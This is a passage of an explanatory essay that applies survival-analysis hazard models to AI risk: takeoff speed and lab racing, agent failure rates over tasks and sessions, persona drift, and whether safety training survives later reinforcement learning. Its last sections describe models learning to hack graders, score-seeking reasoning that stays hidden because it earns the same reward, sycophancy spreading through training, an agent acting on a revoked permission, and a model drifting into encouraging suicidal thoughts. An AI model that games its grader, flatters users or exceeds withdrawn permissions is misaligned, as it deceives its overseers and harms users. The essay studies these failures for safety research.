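The main question is therefore whether safety advances as fast as AI does. If better AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else, faster progress may do no harm. If safety depends on slower things, such as legislation or long experiments, faster progress leaves less time for them. In Gan's scenario, when safety research produces nothing, slowing the takeoff from 18 months to 30 raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, as expected for a state risk.

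Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that a richer society is willing to give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise and then fall as technology advances. In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. The argument is strongest for broad technological progress under a government that responds well to danger, and weaker for a sudden acceleration in one dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that severe enough policy failures could overturn it.

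### When the clock speeds up

AI capability does not increase at a fixed rate the way age does. METR, an independent evaluator, spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

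According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved on the main capability index at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

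METR measured capability, not danger, but its result matters for judging safety work, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the hazard rate depends only on capability and would double every six months at the old pace of progress, which gives a β of 0.116 per month. Suppose also that safety research lowers β by Gan's 0.086. If capability speeds up and safety research does not, the hazard rate grows as follows.

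| Speed of capability progress | Slope per month, after safety research | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 0.029 | 24 months |
| 1.3 times | 0.064 | 11 months |
| 2 times | 0.145 | 4.8 months |
| 3 times | 0.260 | 2.7 months |

If capability grows twice as fast, the slope becomes about five times as steep, because safety research had been offsetting most of the old growth and now offsets much less than half of the new. An evaluator who sees the steeper curve might conclude that the research had stopped working, although it removes as much hazard each month as before. If AI assistance also doubled the pace of safety research, the doubling time would be 12 months.

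Step hazard would make the change harder to interpret. It rises in proportion to the speed of progress, so a sudden acceleration raises the whole curve at once and also makes it steeper. An evaluator could mistake this for two failures of a safety programme when only the speed has changed. To avoid this, the evaluator needs a record of capability alongside the failure counts, and should compare hazard rates at the same capability as well as on the same date.

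### Whether delay makes the eventual failure worse

Reducing the hazard rate may do harm if it only postpones failure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, illustrate this objection with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so giving it to her would make the fall worse.

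Cappelen and colleagues' argument against AI safety measures has the same structure. Safety measures increase the expected damage if a serious failure is certain, failures become worse as AI grows more powerful, and safety measures let AI become more powerful before the first failure. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

An intercept shift on an endlessly rising Gompertz curve fits these premises well. Failure is eventually certain, and halving α delays the curve by one doubling time. If the hazard rate doubles every six months and the damage from a failure doubles every year, the delay makes the eventual failure about 41% more damaging. People gain six months before the failure, but an evaluator who counted only avoided failures in the first year would miss the added damage.

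The most direct reply is that catastrophe need not be certain. In Gan's scenario the danger ends after 18 months, and halving the hazard rate lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 50%. The reduction therefore prevents a catastrophe altogether in a quarter of cases. The danger can also fade gradually. If safety research lowers the slope below zero, the cumulative hazard stays finite. A hazard rate that starts at 0.1% a month and halves every six months gives a total probability of catastrophe of 0.9%.

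Cappelen and colleagues call this reply Optimism and agree that it would work if safety improved faster than danger grew (m > β in Gan's notation). They doubt this is achievable, because safety depends on fallible people and institutions and each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last. They add that even if safety and danger are evenly matched on average, a brief imbalance could be disastrous when AI is powerful enough.

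These are good reasons to expect a minimum level of risk that no amount of research removes. Such a minimum would act like Makeham's constant, γ, and would make failure certain given unlimited time. How soon failure is likely depends on the size of the minimum. At a constant 0.01% a year, the probability of failure within a century is about 1%. A decision about the next few years shouldn't treat failure as imminent just because it is certain eventually.

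The damage may also have a limit. Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote that if it does, the argument applies only until the climber reaches a height from which a fall might be fatal. An irreversible loss of human control would be about as bad in month 12 as in month 18, so postponing it does no extra damage and may leave time to prevent it. The objection is stronger for disasters people can recover from, especially when an early one would have led them to improve their defences.

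Measures that limit the damage of each failure avoid the problem. Cappelen and colleagues treat these as a separate reply, Mitigation, and compare them to a net beneath the climber. A hazard curve doesn't show their benefit, because each failure counts once whether it harms ten people or ten million. To measure it, evaluators would need to record how severe failures are as well as when they happen.

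### Risk compensation

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which is called risk compensation. A lab that learned how to halve the hazard rate might respond by developing AI faster. The simplest response would be to double its speed, shortening Gan's takeoff period to nine months.

The faster lab would spend half as long exposed to each state hazard, but it would have half as long to build safety knowledge before reaching each level of capability. By Gan's formulas, the probability of catastrophe would be about 64%, compared with 50% if the lab had kept its old speed and 75% if it had never made the discovery. The extra speed would therefore cancel more than half of the discovery's benefit.

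Competition gives labs a reason to respond in this way. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that race for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough hazard to make up for the lost chance of winning. When a safety advance halves all hazards, a month of delay removes only half as much hazard, but the prize is as valuable as before, so each lab has less reason to wait.

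Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. The audits can lower risk, but in the model they do not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. Requiring every lab to put 25% of its computing power into safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. If a common rule also slowed the labs down, the probability would fall to 4.1%. Both results come from a calibrated scenario, not from observed lab behavior, but they suggest that compensation is a reason to combine safety work with limits on speed rather than to abandon it.

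Some rules build in compensation. The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the risk each company may create per month, for example at 1%. Under Gan's version of the rule, a lab at the cap may speed up whenever its safety knowledge improves, until its hazard rate is back at the cap. Safety research would then let the lab pass through the dangerous period sooner at the same monthly risk, but it would seem to achieve nothing on a plot of monthly risk, which would be flat.

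Rivals may respond even if the lab does not. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a leading country that slows down while a follower keeps racing. In this scenario, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the leader's own probability of catastrophe but raises the world's. The ceiling slows the leader mostly at high levels of capability, where the follower can catch up and add its own hazard. An evaluator who plotted only the leader's curve would wrongly conclude that the ceiling had reduced the world's risk.

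## Failure rates within long tasks and over long deployments

The everyday failures of AI agents are common enough to measure, unlike catastrophes. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Researchers have tracked how agents' failures vary with the length of a task, the number of turns in a conversation and the number of sessions since deployment.

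The best-known data come from METR. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by the human expert's working time, regardless of how long the agent takes.

### A half-life for AI agents

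Toby Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that these curves might arise because an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with task length measured by how long the task takes a human. The agent's chance of success on a task of length t is then e^(−μt), where μ is constant, and its time horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. We would expect this if a long task is a chain of subtasks and the agent has to complete all of them. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks.

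The proposal fitted the 2025 data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that dataset, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A constant hazard rate implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's noisy estimate was 15 minutes. Both horizons were doubling about every seven months across successive models, as they would if the hazard rate halved every seven months. On this account, each new model shifted the intercept, while the slope within a task stayed at zero.

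Human performance fitted less well. People completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was over 20%. Ord suggested that humans may be better at correcting their mistakes. He also noted that combining people of different abilities would produce the same pattern, and that combining easy and hard tasks could do so for AI agents.

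### Letting the hazard rate change

The Weibull curve is the next simplest model in survival analysis. Its cumulative hazard and hazard rate are

H(t) = (t/s)^k

μ(t) = (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1)

The shape parameter, k, determines how the hazard rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k is one, falls if k is below one, and rises if k is above one. It changes as a power of time, rather than exponentially as in the Gompertz law.

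The scale of a Weibull curve, s, stretches it along the time axis. Doubling s multiplies the hazard rate by 2^(−k) at every point in the task, so a change in scale is also an intercept shift. Under the Gompertz law, stretching time and shifting the intercept have different effects.

In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The fitted shape parameter was below one for every model, which suggested that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Ord describes the values as clustered around 0.6, while *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports Hamilton's range for state-of-the-art models as 0.6 to 0.9. The range is preferable to the single value. The shape parameter for humans was about 0.37.

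The Weibull shape parameter makes a large difference for tasks shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. The formula gives the following results for an agent with a one-hour horizon.

| Shape k | Success on 15-minute tasks | Success on 4-hour tasks | Task length for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard rate) | 84% | 6% | 52 seconds |
| 0.9 | 82% | 9% | 33 seconds |
| 0.6 | 74% | 20% | 3 seconds |
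| 0.37 (the human value) | 66% | 31% | under 0.1 seconds |

The last column shows how far these curves extrapolate from the data. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better overall than the Weibull curve, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. An evaluator who needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time can't determine that horizon from data collected around the 50% mark.

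Ord also observed that the shape had barely changed as models improved, and that progress had come from increases in the scale. With a shape of 0.6, a model with 32 times the horizon of the previous model has one-eighth of the hazard rate at every point in a task. The usual test would classify these improvements as intercept shifts, with no change in how risk develops. But that test rests on the assumption that a curve fitted across many tasks describes what happens within each one.

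### What task length alone cannot show

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a constant hazard rate of 0.2% a minute, and half are hard, with a constant rate of 5% a minute.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success | Apparent hazard rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| 10 minutes | 98% | 61% | 79% | 2.0% |
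| 60 minutes | 89% | 5% | 47% | 0.5% |
| 120 minutes | 79% | 0.2% | 39% | 0.2% |

The apparent hazard rate falls by more than 90%, even though the agent never becomes less likely to fail as any one task goes on. This is another effect of hidden heterogeneity, here among tasks rather than animals.

METR's curve has the form S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the time horizon and b is the steepness. Zhao shows that if b is one or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can reproduce the curve exactly. More generally, if every task has a Weibull hazard with the same shape k but its own difficulty, any k greater than or equal to b can produce the same curve. So if b is 0.8, the hazard rate within tasks could be falling, constant or rising.

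A fitted Weibull shape has the same limitation. A value of 0.6 shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6, because mixing easy and hard tasks can make a rising hazard rate look like a falling one, but not the reverse. When Zhao simulated tasks of mixed difficulty, each with a constant hazard rate, the fitted shape was 0.53. Hamilton's values are therefore lower bounds, and more data of the same kind wouldn't improve them.

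The improvement across models is still real, since newer models succeed more often at each task length. The steady shape is harder to interpret because it may reflect a steady mixture of tasks in METR's collection and have little to do with the agents.

### Running the same task twice

Running an agent more than once on each task can help show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If they differ greatly, the agent will tend to succeed both times at some and fail both times at others. If the tasks are equally hard, success on one run doesn't help predict success on the next.

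Zhao uses this to measure k. Suppose a task of difficulty z and length t has a cumulative hazard of zH(t). The agent completes it with probability e^(−zH(t)), and completes it in both of two independent runs with probability e^(−2zH(t)), so requiring success in both runs has the same effect as doubling the cumulative hazard. Under a Weibull curve, making the task 2^(1/k) times as long also doubles the cumulative hazard. The share of tasks of length t that the agent completes in both runs should therefore equal the share of tasks of length 2^(1/k) × t that it completes in a single run.

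If the hazard rate is constant, succeeding at two one-hour tasks is exactly as hard as succeeding at one two-hour task. If k is 2, it is only as hard as succeeding at one 85-minute task. With a steepness b of 0.8, the formula gives these results for tasks at the 50% horizon.

| Shape k within tasks | Hazard rate during a task | Success in one run | Success in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls | 50% | 33% |
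| 1 | Constant | 50% | 36% |
| 2 | Rises | 50% | 43% |

The method requires runs of the same task to be independent, so a server fault that spoils several runs at once would bias it towards finding a rising hazard rate. It also requires the mix of difficulty to be the same at every task length.

### The same steps inside a longer task

METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so to interpret k as describing what happens during a task, an analyst has to assume that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. An analyst can rarely tell that it is false from results recorded only at the end of a task, because success falls more steeply with length whether long tasks are harder from the start or agents get worse along the way.

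Zhao tested the assumption by recording whether models were still correct at a fixed checkpoint. Each model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and had to multiply and add at every step. The first half of the long version was identical to the short version. Zhao preregistered and ran four experiments, each with 100 new problems and eight runs of each problem at each length.

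| Experiment | Model | Steps in short and long versions | Drop in success on the shared steps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7–20.1) |
| Replication, original settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8–18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3–17.6) |
| Breakdown of causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1–14.1) |
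| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0–36.7) |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the problem ended there, but only 573 of 800 did when it continued to step 48. The prefix assumption, that a problem's total length doesn't affect performance on its early steps, failed in every test. With Qwen3-8B, most of the extra failures came just before the halfway point of the longer problem. In the replication with recommended settings, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short version and 13.4% in the long one.

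Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of coefficients, even though they added only 144 tokens (fragments of text) to the prompt. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of it. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and posed the second half as a new problem, the failure rate returned to that of a short problem. Splitting a task this way could be a useful safety intervention, but in real work someone would first have to verify the intermediate result.

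The checkpoints also allow a test that doesn't need the prefix assumption. If hazard accumulated no faster in the second half of a run than in the first, the chance of getting through 48 steps would be at least the square of the chance of getting through 24. In the pilot, it was on average about 50 percentage points below that square, so the hazard rate must have risen during at least some of the problems. The pilot used only arithmetic exercises and two fairly small models, so it doesn't show how agents behave in longer and more varied work.

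Zhao then applied the repeated-run method to METR's two public datasets, which contain about 64,000 runs. None of the main analyses found a falling hazard rate within tasks. A comparison of runs from different batches indicated a rising rate for all five leading models in the older dataset and for three of five in the newer one. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human workers, the evidence of a rising rate disappeared for all ten leading models in the newer dataset.

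Even the positive results depend on the prefix assumption, and the kind of failure seen in the experiments would make k look too high. We therefore don't know whether real agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. An evaluator shouldn't conclude from a success curve alone that a training method has changed the shape.

### When mistakes persist

Step-by-step records seem to be more direct evidence. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on four kinds of synthetic task and analysed 10,664 attempts. In the longer attempts, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal concludes that the hazard rate rises.

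That doesn't follow from the accuracy figures, because agents rarely recovered after a mistake. If errors persist, accuracy falls even when the chance of a first error stays constant. For example, suppose 38% of attempts go wrong at the first step, and each of the others has a one-in-three chance of going wrong by the end, at a constant hazard rate. Average accuracy would then fall from 0.58 to 0.44.

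Mittal's tool-use task provides better evidence. Agents had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at four steps, 87% of the time at eight and 13% of the time at 16. A constant hazard rate would have given 76% at 16 steps. A mixture of easy and hard chains would make the decline gentler, so it can't explain this sharp fall. Long chains may still have been harder from the start, as in Zhao's experiments.

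Mittal also changed how the agents received information in the other three kinds of task. Each doubling in the number of steps normally cut the odds of success by about 36%. Shortening the context to a summary and recent messages worsened the slope, so that each doubling cut the odds by 50%. Giving the agent all the operations in one message lowered success overall but left the rate of decline about the same, so it worsened the intercept rather than the slope.

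Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline. This seems to conflict with Zhao's finding about longer lists, but the two researchers changed different things. Shortening the context in Mittal's experiment also removed the agent's record of its earlier work, and may have done harm for that reason.

### Agents that age across sessions

An agent that stays in use for months faces a different problem, because its memory changes even though its model may not. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called AgingBench to measure the effects. It reports about 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each, covering ten memory systems and six everyday settings such as software planning and personal scheduling. In the main experiments, the agents answered test questions at ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50.

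Zhu and colleagues distinguish four ways in which agents age.

- Compression: the agent loses details when it summarises or rewrites its memory.
- Interference: the right fact is still in memory, but similar entries crowd it out.
- Revision: a fact changes and the agent keeps using the old version.
- Maintenance: an event such as replacing the model makes the agent lose what it knew.

The table gives the losses for three memory systems, each with an older and a newer model. Compression is the share of facts missing from memory by session 50, and interference is the fall in accuracy on facts still in memory. Revision is the share of changed facts for which the agent gave an outdated answer. Maintenance is the extra loss of stored facts after the researchers replaced the model at session 30, so a negative value is a gain.

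| Memory system | Model | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw history | gpt-4o-mini | 0% | 37% | 57% | 0% |
| | gpt-6-luna | 0% | 37% | 54% | 0% |
| Notes the model manages itself | gpt-4o-mini | 76% | 17% | 50% | −21% |
| | gpt-6-luna | 9% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| Memory the model repeatedly consolidates | gpt-4o-mini | 88% | 16% | 19% | 7% |
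| | gpt-6-luna | 97% | 17% | 4% | −1% |

A better model helped greatly when it wrote its own notes, but it made no difference to interference in the raw history, because the search system selected the passages the model saw. Upgrades could also do damage. Zhu and colleagues compared each replacement with a matching run that kept the original model, much as biologists compare flies that switch diets with flies that don't. A consolidated memory maintained by claude-haiku-4.5 lost an additional 64% of its stored facts after the switch to another model.

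To find which part had failed, Zhu and colleagues replaced the agent's components with ideal versions. The agent answered first with its own memory and search, then with a perfect search of its own memory, and finally with the relevant passages from the original history. Suppose its accuracy in these three conditions is 50%, 65% and 90%. Search errors then account for 15 points, errors in writing the memory for 25, and errors in using the information in front of it for the remaining 10. Zhu and colleagues treat this breakdown as a guide to what needs repair, not as an exact division of causes.

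An evaluator who counted complaints or refusals would miss most of the decline in performance. As competing entries accumulated, agents that searched the raw history increasingly gave another person's details in fluent, confident answers. Agents also did worse when a request depended on a remembered fact without naming it, such as asking for an email to "my gym". This gap appeared in the earliest sessions and grew with the history in most systems, so the wording of a request affected both the level of performance and its trend. Only a minority of the failed replies asked the user for the missing information.

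### Slowing drift in a conversation

Models can also depart from their instructions within a single conversation, which is called drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) tested ways of slowing it. The researchers told four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to play a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. After every four turns, four AI judges rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 as the models drifted out of character.

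Some models received a short reminder or a repeat of the full character description, either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score drifted too far. Others received a correction from a separate model, which addressed symptoms that had faded or become exaggerated. The table shows how quickly the score fell from the second checkpoint onwards, once the interventions could take effect.

| Intervention | Points lost per checkpoint | Reduction in the rate of decline |
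|---|---|---|
| None | 2.39 | – |
| Reminder, fixed schedule | 1.86 | 22% |
| Reminder, when drift appeared | 1.74 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 1.56 | 35% |
| Full description, when drift appeared | 1.47 | 38% |
| Specific correction, when drift appeared | 0.32 | 87% |

The interventions seem to have changed the slope, but the scores between checkpoints suggest that the fixed schedules did not slow the decline between prompts. On average, the model's score rose by 0.82 points when it had just received the full description and fell by 5.19 points over intervals without a prompt. The average fall includes the steep decline at the start of every conversation, which was about 8 points in the untreated group. After removing a fall of that size, the later intervals without a prompt still show a loss of nearly 4 points each, faster than in untreated conversations.

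The score therefore returned towards its old curve whenever the prompts stopped. Each prompt applied only to the next reply, so its effect was a temporary cut, and repeating these cuts made the average slope gentler. The fixed schedule also placed a prompt just before the final measurement, which made the last score look better. A proper withdrawal test would stop the prompts halfway through the conversation and continue without them.

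The specific corrections had a much larger effect, though the comparison may overstate their advantage. The separate model wrote them using ratings on the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to judge success. A better test would score the character on traits the corrections did not target.

Drift may also level off, leaving no continuing rise to slow. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far three models' word-by-word predictions departed from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. In conversations of about ten turns or fewer, the gap fluctuated around a stable level. In simulated customer-service conversations, reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average gap by 6% to 12%. This looks more like a small change in level than a change in slope.

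Dongre and colleagues argue that a restoring force pulls models back towards the stable level, because a large gap at one turn tends to shrink at the next. But random scatter around a fixed average produces the same pattern, and the estimate for LLaMA-3.1-70B is almost exactly what pure scatter would give. That model's estimated stable level also rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. The conversations were too short to show whether drift would resume later.

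Both studies concern models that stop following a role or a goal. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied drift that leads to harm. They found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how closely a model behaves like the helpful assistant it usually is. Coding and other practical tasks kept models close to this usual behavior, but emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

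Lu and colleagues reduced such responses by keeping the internal activity within its normal range, without making the models less capable. This limits how far a model can drift, so it should have little effect early in a conversation and more later. Comparing average failure rates would miss that difference. The number of turns is also a poor measure of drift, since a hundred turns of coding may produce less of it than ten turns about a personal crisis.

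### From reliability to safety

Apart from the work of Lu and colleagues, nearly all of this research measures reliability rather than harm. A wrong answer in a chain of sums is harmless, and a model that stops playing the role of a student may just have gone back to acting as an ordinary assistant.

Some safety failures are reliability failures with worse consequences. If a user withdraws an agent's permission to delete files and the agent later acts on the old permission, that is the kind of revision failure AgingBench measures. The raw-history system with gpt-4o-mini gave outdated answers for 57% of changed facts, a rate that would be alarming if the facts were permissions. For accidents like these, the reliability studies suggest where the risk might grow and which component to repair.

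Task failure rates are a poor guide to harm that an agent pursues competently, whether because a user asks for it or because the agent has acquired a harmful aim. Greater reliability makes this kind of harm more likely to succeed. With a constant hazard rate, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete a harmful four-hour task 6% of the time, and an agent with a four-hour horizon would complete it 50% of the time. The intercept shift that made the agent eight times as likely to finish a useful four-hour task would also make it eight times as likely to finish the harmful one.

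Reliability curves are therefore more relevant to safety if AI systems fail unpredictably more often than they fail by consistently pursuing wrong goals. In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) discusses a paper in which Anthropic researchers argue that advanced AI will fail unpredictably. Kinne argues that this claim needs closer scrutiny before it shapes governance.

Rare failures are also much harder to analyse. METR's agents fail often enough to show the rough shape of a curve, but even their hazard rate within tasks is uncertain. If an agent caused serious harm in one task out of a thousand, 10,000 runs would produce about ten cases. If the hazard rate were twice as high in the second half of a task, we would expect about seven of the ten to occur there, a split that could easily occur by chance even if the rate were constant. Evaluators can produce more failures with deliberately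 difficult tests, but the resulting curve might differ from the one for ordinary use.

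## Whether safety training survives further training

Developers often keep training a model after safety training. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and each training step makes high-scoring responses more likely. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that produced more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. The model's improvement showed no sign of levelling off, which gives developers a reason to train even longer.

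Bad behaviour that safety training has made rare may become common again during further training. We can measure how quickly this happens, using training steps as the unit of time.

### A simple selection model

A trait here means any measurable tendency in a model's responses, such as flattering the user or cheating on tests. Suppose a share p of responses show the trait, so its odds are p/(1 − p). One training step multiplies the probability of responses with the trait by w₁ and the probability of the rest by w₀. The odds are then w₁/w₀ times what they were. If we write this ratio as e^s and assume that it is the same at every step, the odds after t steps are

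odds(t) = odds(0) × e^(st)

Taking logarithms gives

ln odds(t) = ln odds(0) + st

This is a straight line, like the Gompertz law on a logarithmic plot. The starting odds correspond to α, and the selection strength s corresponds to β. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares the process to Bayesian reasoning, with the starting odds as the prior and the rewards as the evidence.

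Safety training before the run can lower the starting odds. If it lowers them a hundredfold, the trait takes ln(100)/s, or about 4.6/s, more steps to reach any given level. With an s of 0.01 per step, the delay is 461 steps. Changing what the grader rewards alters s instead. The table shows the share of responses that show a trait, starting from 1%.

| Training steps | No intervention | Starting odds cut a hundredfold | s halved to 0.005 |
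|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 60% | 1.5% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 69% | 60% |
| 1,500 | 100% | 99.7% | 95% |

The intervention with the lower start is better until step 921, and the one with the smaller s is better after that. If a new reward makes s negative, the trait dies out no matter how common it was at first.

### Where the analogy with α and β breaks down

The analogy works well while the trait is rare, because its odds are then almost equal to its share of responses. If the trait causes harm in proportion to how often it appears, a model released after t training steps has a hazard rate of roughly c × odds(0) × e^(st), where c is a constant. This is the Gompertz law with α = c × odds(0) and β = s. Failures happen after release, when t has stopped increasing, so an intervention that delays the trait by more steps than remain in training is as good as one that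 removes it permanently.

The Gompertz comparison works less well once the trait is common, because a share can't exceed 100%. Under the Gompertz law, cutting α a hundredfold leaves the hazard rate a hundred times lower for good. In the selection model, the odds stay a hundred times lower but the share of harmful responses does not, so an intercept shift in the odds cuts the hazard rate only temporarily. The share is a fortieth of what it would otherwise have been at step 500, more than two-thirds at step 1,000, and almost the same by step 1,500.

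The selection model also assumes that s is constant. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation in which a response's probability changes in proportion to that probability times an advantage term, plus random noise. Biologists use equations of this form, called replicator dynamics, to model competing genes or strategies. The odds would grow exponentially if the advantage terms were fixed, but these terms depend on how likely every other response is, so s changes as the model learns.

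A toy model by the research group Geodesic gives a quite different s for rare traits. Each possible response has a score that determines its probability. A training step changes the score by an amount proportional to the response's probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. With only two responses, whose rewards differ by Δr, the log odds then change at a rate of

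s = 2ηp(1 − p)Δr

where η is the learning rate. When p is small, s is nearly proportional to p, because the model learns little from something it seldom does.

This makes a low start far more valuable. A trait that starts at 0.01% takes twice as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1% if s is constant, and about 93 times as long under Geodesic's rule. Neither formula is likely to fit a language model exactly, because the model's responses all depend on the same parameters. But their predictions differ so much that an evaluator can't work out the delay from a single measurement of s.

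Chance also matters, because training can reinforce a rare response only if the model produces it. In 100 million attempts, a response with a 1-in-10,000 chance per attempt would appear about 10,000 times, even if training never made it more common. A response with a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt would have only about a 10% chance of appearing at all.

### When a low start lasts

In Geodesic's examples, whether a low initial rate of hacking lasts depends on the reward. In one example, a model can honestly solve 80% of its tasks, while a hack that fools the grader works every time. If hacks are rare at the start, the model first learns to solve the tasks honestly. With enough further training, it switches to the hack because the hack earns more reward, so starting with few hacks only delays the switch. In simulations with small samples, some runs found a hack by chance early on and learned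 it, when they should have learned the honest solution first.

In another example, two patterns of thinking earn exactly the same reward. One model might complete a coding task to help the user and another to score well, but the grader evaluates only the code. Whichever pattern starts out more common becomes even more common, because both have the same advantage and the common one receives larger updates. So if the score-seeking pattern starts out rare, it stays rare indefinitely, and further training makes it rarer. The two patterns may still lead to very different behaviour outside training, where what scores well can differ from what helps the user.

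Developers can also make a low start last by penalising the model for moving away from where it began. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the policy that such training eventually reaches on the training prompts. If κ is the strength of the penalty and correct answers earn one unit more than wrong ones, the formula implies that

final odds = odds(0) × e^(1/κ)

The same algebra applies to any trait that earns one more unit of reward. With a penalty of κ = 0.2, the odds grow at most 148-fold, however long training continues. A trait that started at 1% ends at 60%, while one with a hundredth of the starting odds ends at 1.5%. With κ = 0.05, both end close to 100%. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to stop the trait's growth before it becomes common, but a penalty that strong also limits how much the model learns about its tasks.

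### The Price equation and trait hitchhiking

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection, needs no assumption about a constant s. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it for the training of language models. They give each response a trait score, which measures how strongly it shows the trait, and a weight w, which is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

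change in average trait = Cov(w, trait score) + average of (w × change in trait score)

The first term, selection, is the covariance between weight and trait score. It is positive if the step tends to make responses with high trait scores more likely. The second term, transmission, captures changes in the score of the same response after the step. It is zero for a trait visible in the text, since a flattering reply is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for traits measured inside the model, where training may change how the model represents a concept.

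For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the selection term simplifies to p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀). Suppose 10% of responses flatter the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of those responses by 1.09 and of all others by 0.99. The share of flattering responses rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.9 percentage points, to 10.9%. The odds grow by a factor of 1.10, so s at this step is 0.096. The simple selection model is the special case in which this factor is the same at every step.

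According to the equation, a trait that tends to accompany high-scoring responses will spread with them, even if the grader doesn't reward the trait itself. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They compare it to Dmitry Belyaev's experiment with silver foxes, which began in 1959. Belyaev selected the foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

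Soubki and colleagues first tested the idea on a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Rewards depended on each answer's hidden quality, and the trait was either more or less common among good answers. Over 2,000 updates, the trait rose when it was positively associated with quality and fell when the association was negative, but it could not change if no answer displayed it.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right and trained the model three times at each setting. They measured sycophancy by changing the wrong suggestion and checking whether the model's answer changed to match it.

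| Suggestions correct in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
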